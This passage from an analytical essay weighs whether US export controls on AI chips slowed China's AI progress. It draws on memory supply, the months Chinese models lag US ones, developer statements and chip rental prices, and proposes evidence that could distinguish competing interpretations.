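Memory may limit output more than the factories that make the processors, because the December 2024 rules restrict China's access to foreign high-bandwidth memory. If each AI chip needs eight stacks and a company has 2 million in stock, it can finish only 250,000 chips, even if its factory makes a million processors. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese memory maker CXMT aims for 30% of the market for ordinary memory by 2030. That would help it make high-bandwidth memory, but it would also need to be able to stack and connect the layers, so its share of the ordinary memory market is a poor guide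 to how many AI chips China can complete.

Chip counts also don't measure whether developers want to use the chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, badly documented and unstable. According to the paper, Chinese developers will probably prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, but will use Chinese chips at extra cost when they can't get Western ones.

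### The lag of Chinese models

Epoch AI reported at the start of 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. The formula for catching up gives a rough idea of whether a shortage of compute could explain that. Suppose Chinese developers always train with a tenth of the compute that the leaders use, that both groups increase their compute fivefold each year, and that better methods, available to everyone, triple what each operation achieves. Effective compute then grows fifteenfold a year, and the Chinese developers stay behind by

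ln(10) / ln(15) = 0.85 years

or about ten months. If methods improve sixfold a year, the lag is about eight months. The observed seven months is close to both, so a compute shortage of that size could explain the whole lag. But the calculation would give the same answer if Chinese companies had a tenth of the compute because they had less money. Distillation, meanwhile, can shorten the lag without any change in the supply of chips.

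Chinese models look better when judged by test scores. *US vs China*, citing Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percentage points, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 in early 2023. The older figure is a range and the newer one is a single number, so they may come from different tests.

Score gaps also shrink as models approach full marks. If two models score 60% and 80%, the gap is 20 points. If they later score 96% and 98%, the gap is 2 points, although the weaker model still makes twice as many mistakes. Measuring the lag in months avoids this problem, but the result depends on the choice of tests and on which models developers have released. American companies sometimes hold back their best models, which makes the measured lag too short.

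### What Chinese developers report

Chinese developers have repeatedly complained of a shortage of compute. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in July 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model has less world knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, whereas OpenAI could devote a great deal to research.

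Companies may blame a chip shortage for weaknesses that have other causes, or hope to persuade Washington to relax the rules. But the Chinese government wants the world to believe that the controls have failed, so developers gain little at home by admitting that the controls hurt them. The comment about V3.2 is the most useful of the three because it identifies a specific weakness in the model. None of the comments shows how much better the models would have been with more chips.

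### Three readings of the record

On one reading, the controls slowed China's AI progress. China has perhaps a tenth of the world's compute, its developers report shortages, and its best models have stayed behind American ones. But American companies also had more capital and started earlier, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap the controls caused.

On another view, the controls hastened China's independence in chip making. Chinese chip makers gained customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and when the United States agreed to license the H20 again in 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it. But China's chip plan is older than the controls, so only growth beyond what the plan would have produced anyway can be attributed to them. The controls also restricted the equipment that Chinese factories needed. Chinese companies might therefore have more money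 for chip making but worse machines to spend it on, and the net effect could be positive or negative.

A third group argues that the United States enforced the controls too loosely to test the idea. Epoch AI's median estimate is that about a third of China's compute was smuggled, and the amount China rented is not publicly known. For most of the period, Nvidia could also legally sell chips it had designed to comply with the rules. In September 2024 the Financial Times reported that small Chinese cloud companies charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, a leading chip of 2020, while similar servers cost about $10 in the United States. If the controls had caused a binding shortage, the servers should have been more expensive in China. But the A100 was already old, so China could have had a surplus of A100s and still been short of newer chips.

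Medical researchers face a similar problem when some patients in a trial don't take their pills. They can estimate the effect of prescribing the drug, which includes the patients who ignored it, or the effect of taking it. A government deciding whether to adopt export controls mostly needs to know the effect of imposing them, leaks included, because its own controls will leak too. Someone who wants to know whether compute limits AI needs to know the effect of actually cutting off the chips. People who argue that the controls were too loose should also state in advance how tight controls would have to be to work, because otherwise they can explain away any failure.

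These readings are compatible. The controls may have added several months to China's lag while giving China a reason to build factories that will reduce the lag after 2030. Stricter enforcement might have increased both effects.

### Evidence that would separate them

The readings make different predictions about evidence that researchers could collect.

| Evidence | The controls slowed China | They hastened its independence | They were too loose to test |
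|---|---|---|---|
| Price of renting the same recent chip in China and elsewhere | Much higher in China | Higher at first, then falling as Chinese chips replace it | About the same |
| Chinese output of AI chips | At or below the path that the earlier plans implied | Well above that path | Close to that path |
| Lag of Chinese models after stricter enforcement | Grows moderately | Grows briefly, then shrinks | Grows sharply |

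Rental prices may be the best of these measures, because they reflect smuggled, rented and lawful supply without requiring a count of the chips. If an hour on a B300 costs twice as much in Shenzhen as in Singapore, Chinese developers are short of compute, whatever the customs records show. A researcher would need prices from real contracts, adjusted for differences in electricity costs and service quality. A high price would not measure how much AI progress the shortage had prevented.

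Comparing Chinese chip output with a baseline of what it would have been without the controls is more useful than looking at the total. A researcher could estimate this baseline from investment and production before October 2022, and check it against kinds of chips that the controls didn't cover. If Chinese companies expanded production of AI chips much faster than production of simple chips for cars and household appliances, that would support the view that the controls hastened China's independence from foreign chips. The AI boom would have increased demand for AI chips anyway, so the researcher would also need to compare Chinese chip makers with those in countries that could still buy from Nvidia.

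The November 2026 rule lets researchers observe what happens when enforcement changes. Applications from existing data centres should show how much compute Chinese companies were renting above the limit, although BIS may not publish them. If the total were only a few hundred thousand H100 equivalents, remote access would have done little to weaken the controls. If it were several million, earlier evaluations would have been of a control that Chinese developers could largely avoid. The monthly reports for the five countries add information about deliveries to American-owned recipients, but not about the smugglers' customers.

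A stricter rule is unlikely to lengthen the lag before the second half of 2027, because existing data centres have until mid-February 2027 to get licences and developers need months to train and release a model. In the meantime, companies may receive licensed H200s. President Trump has also suggested that the United States could sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. That prospect could weaken China's incentive to replace them, just as the expectation of renewed supply weakened Japanese buyers' incentive to replace rare earths. China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, and these could disrupt American production.

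An evaluator could reduce the confusion by publishing a forecast before the data arrive. The forecast would include the expected lag, the expected rental price in China at the end of 2027 with and without the rule, and assumptions about H200 deliveries. BIS could do this better than outsiders because it has the licence records. Outside researchers could still start collecting rental prices now, before data centres have to stop or apply for licences, because the prices may be impossible to reconstruct later.
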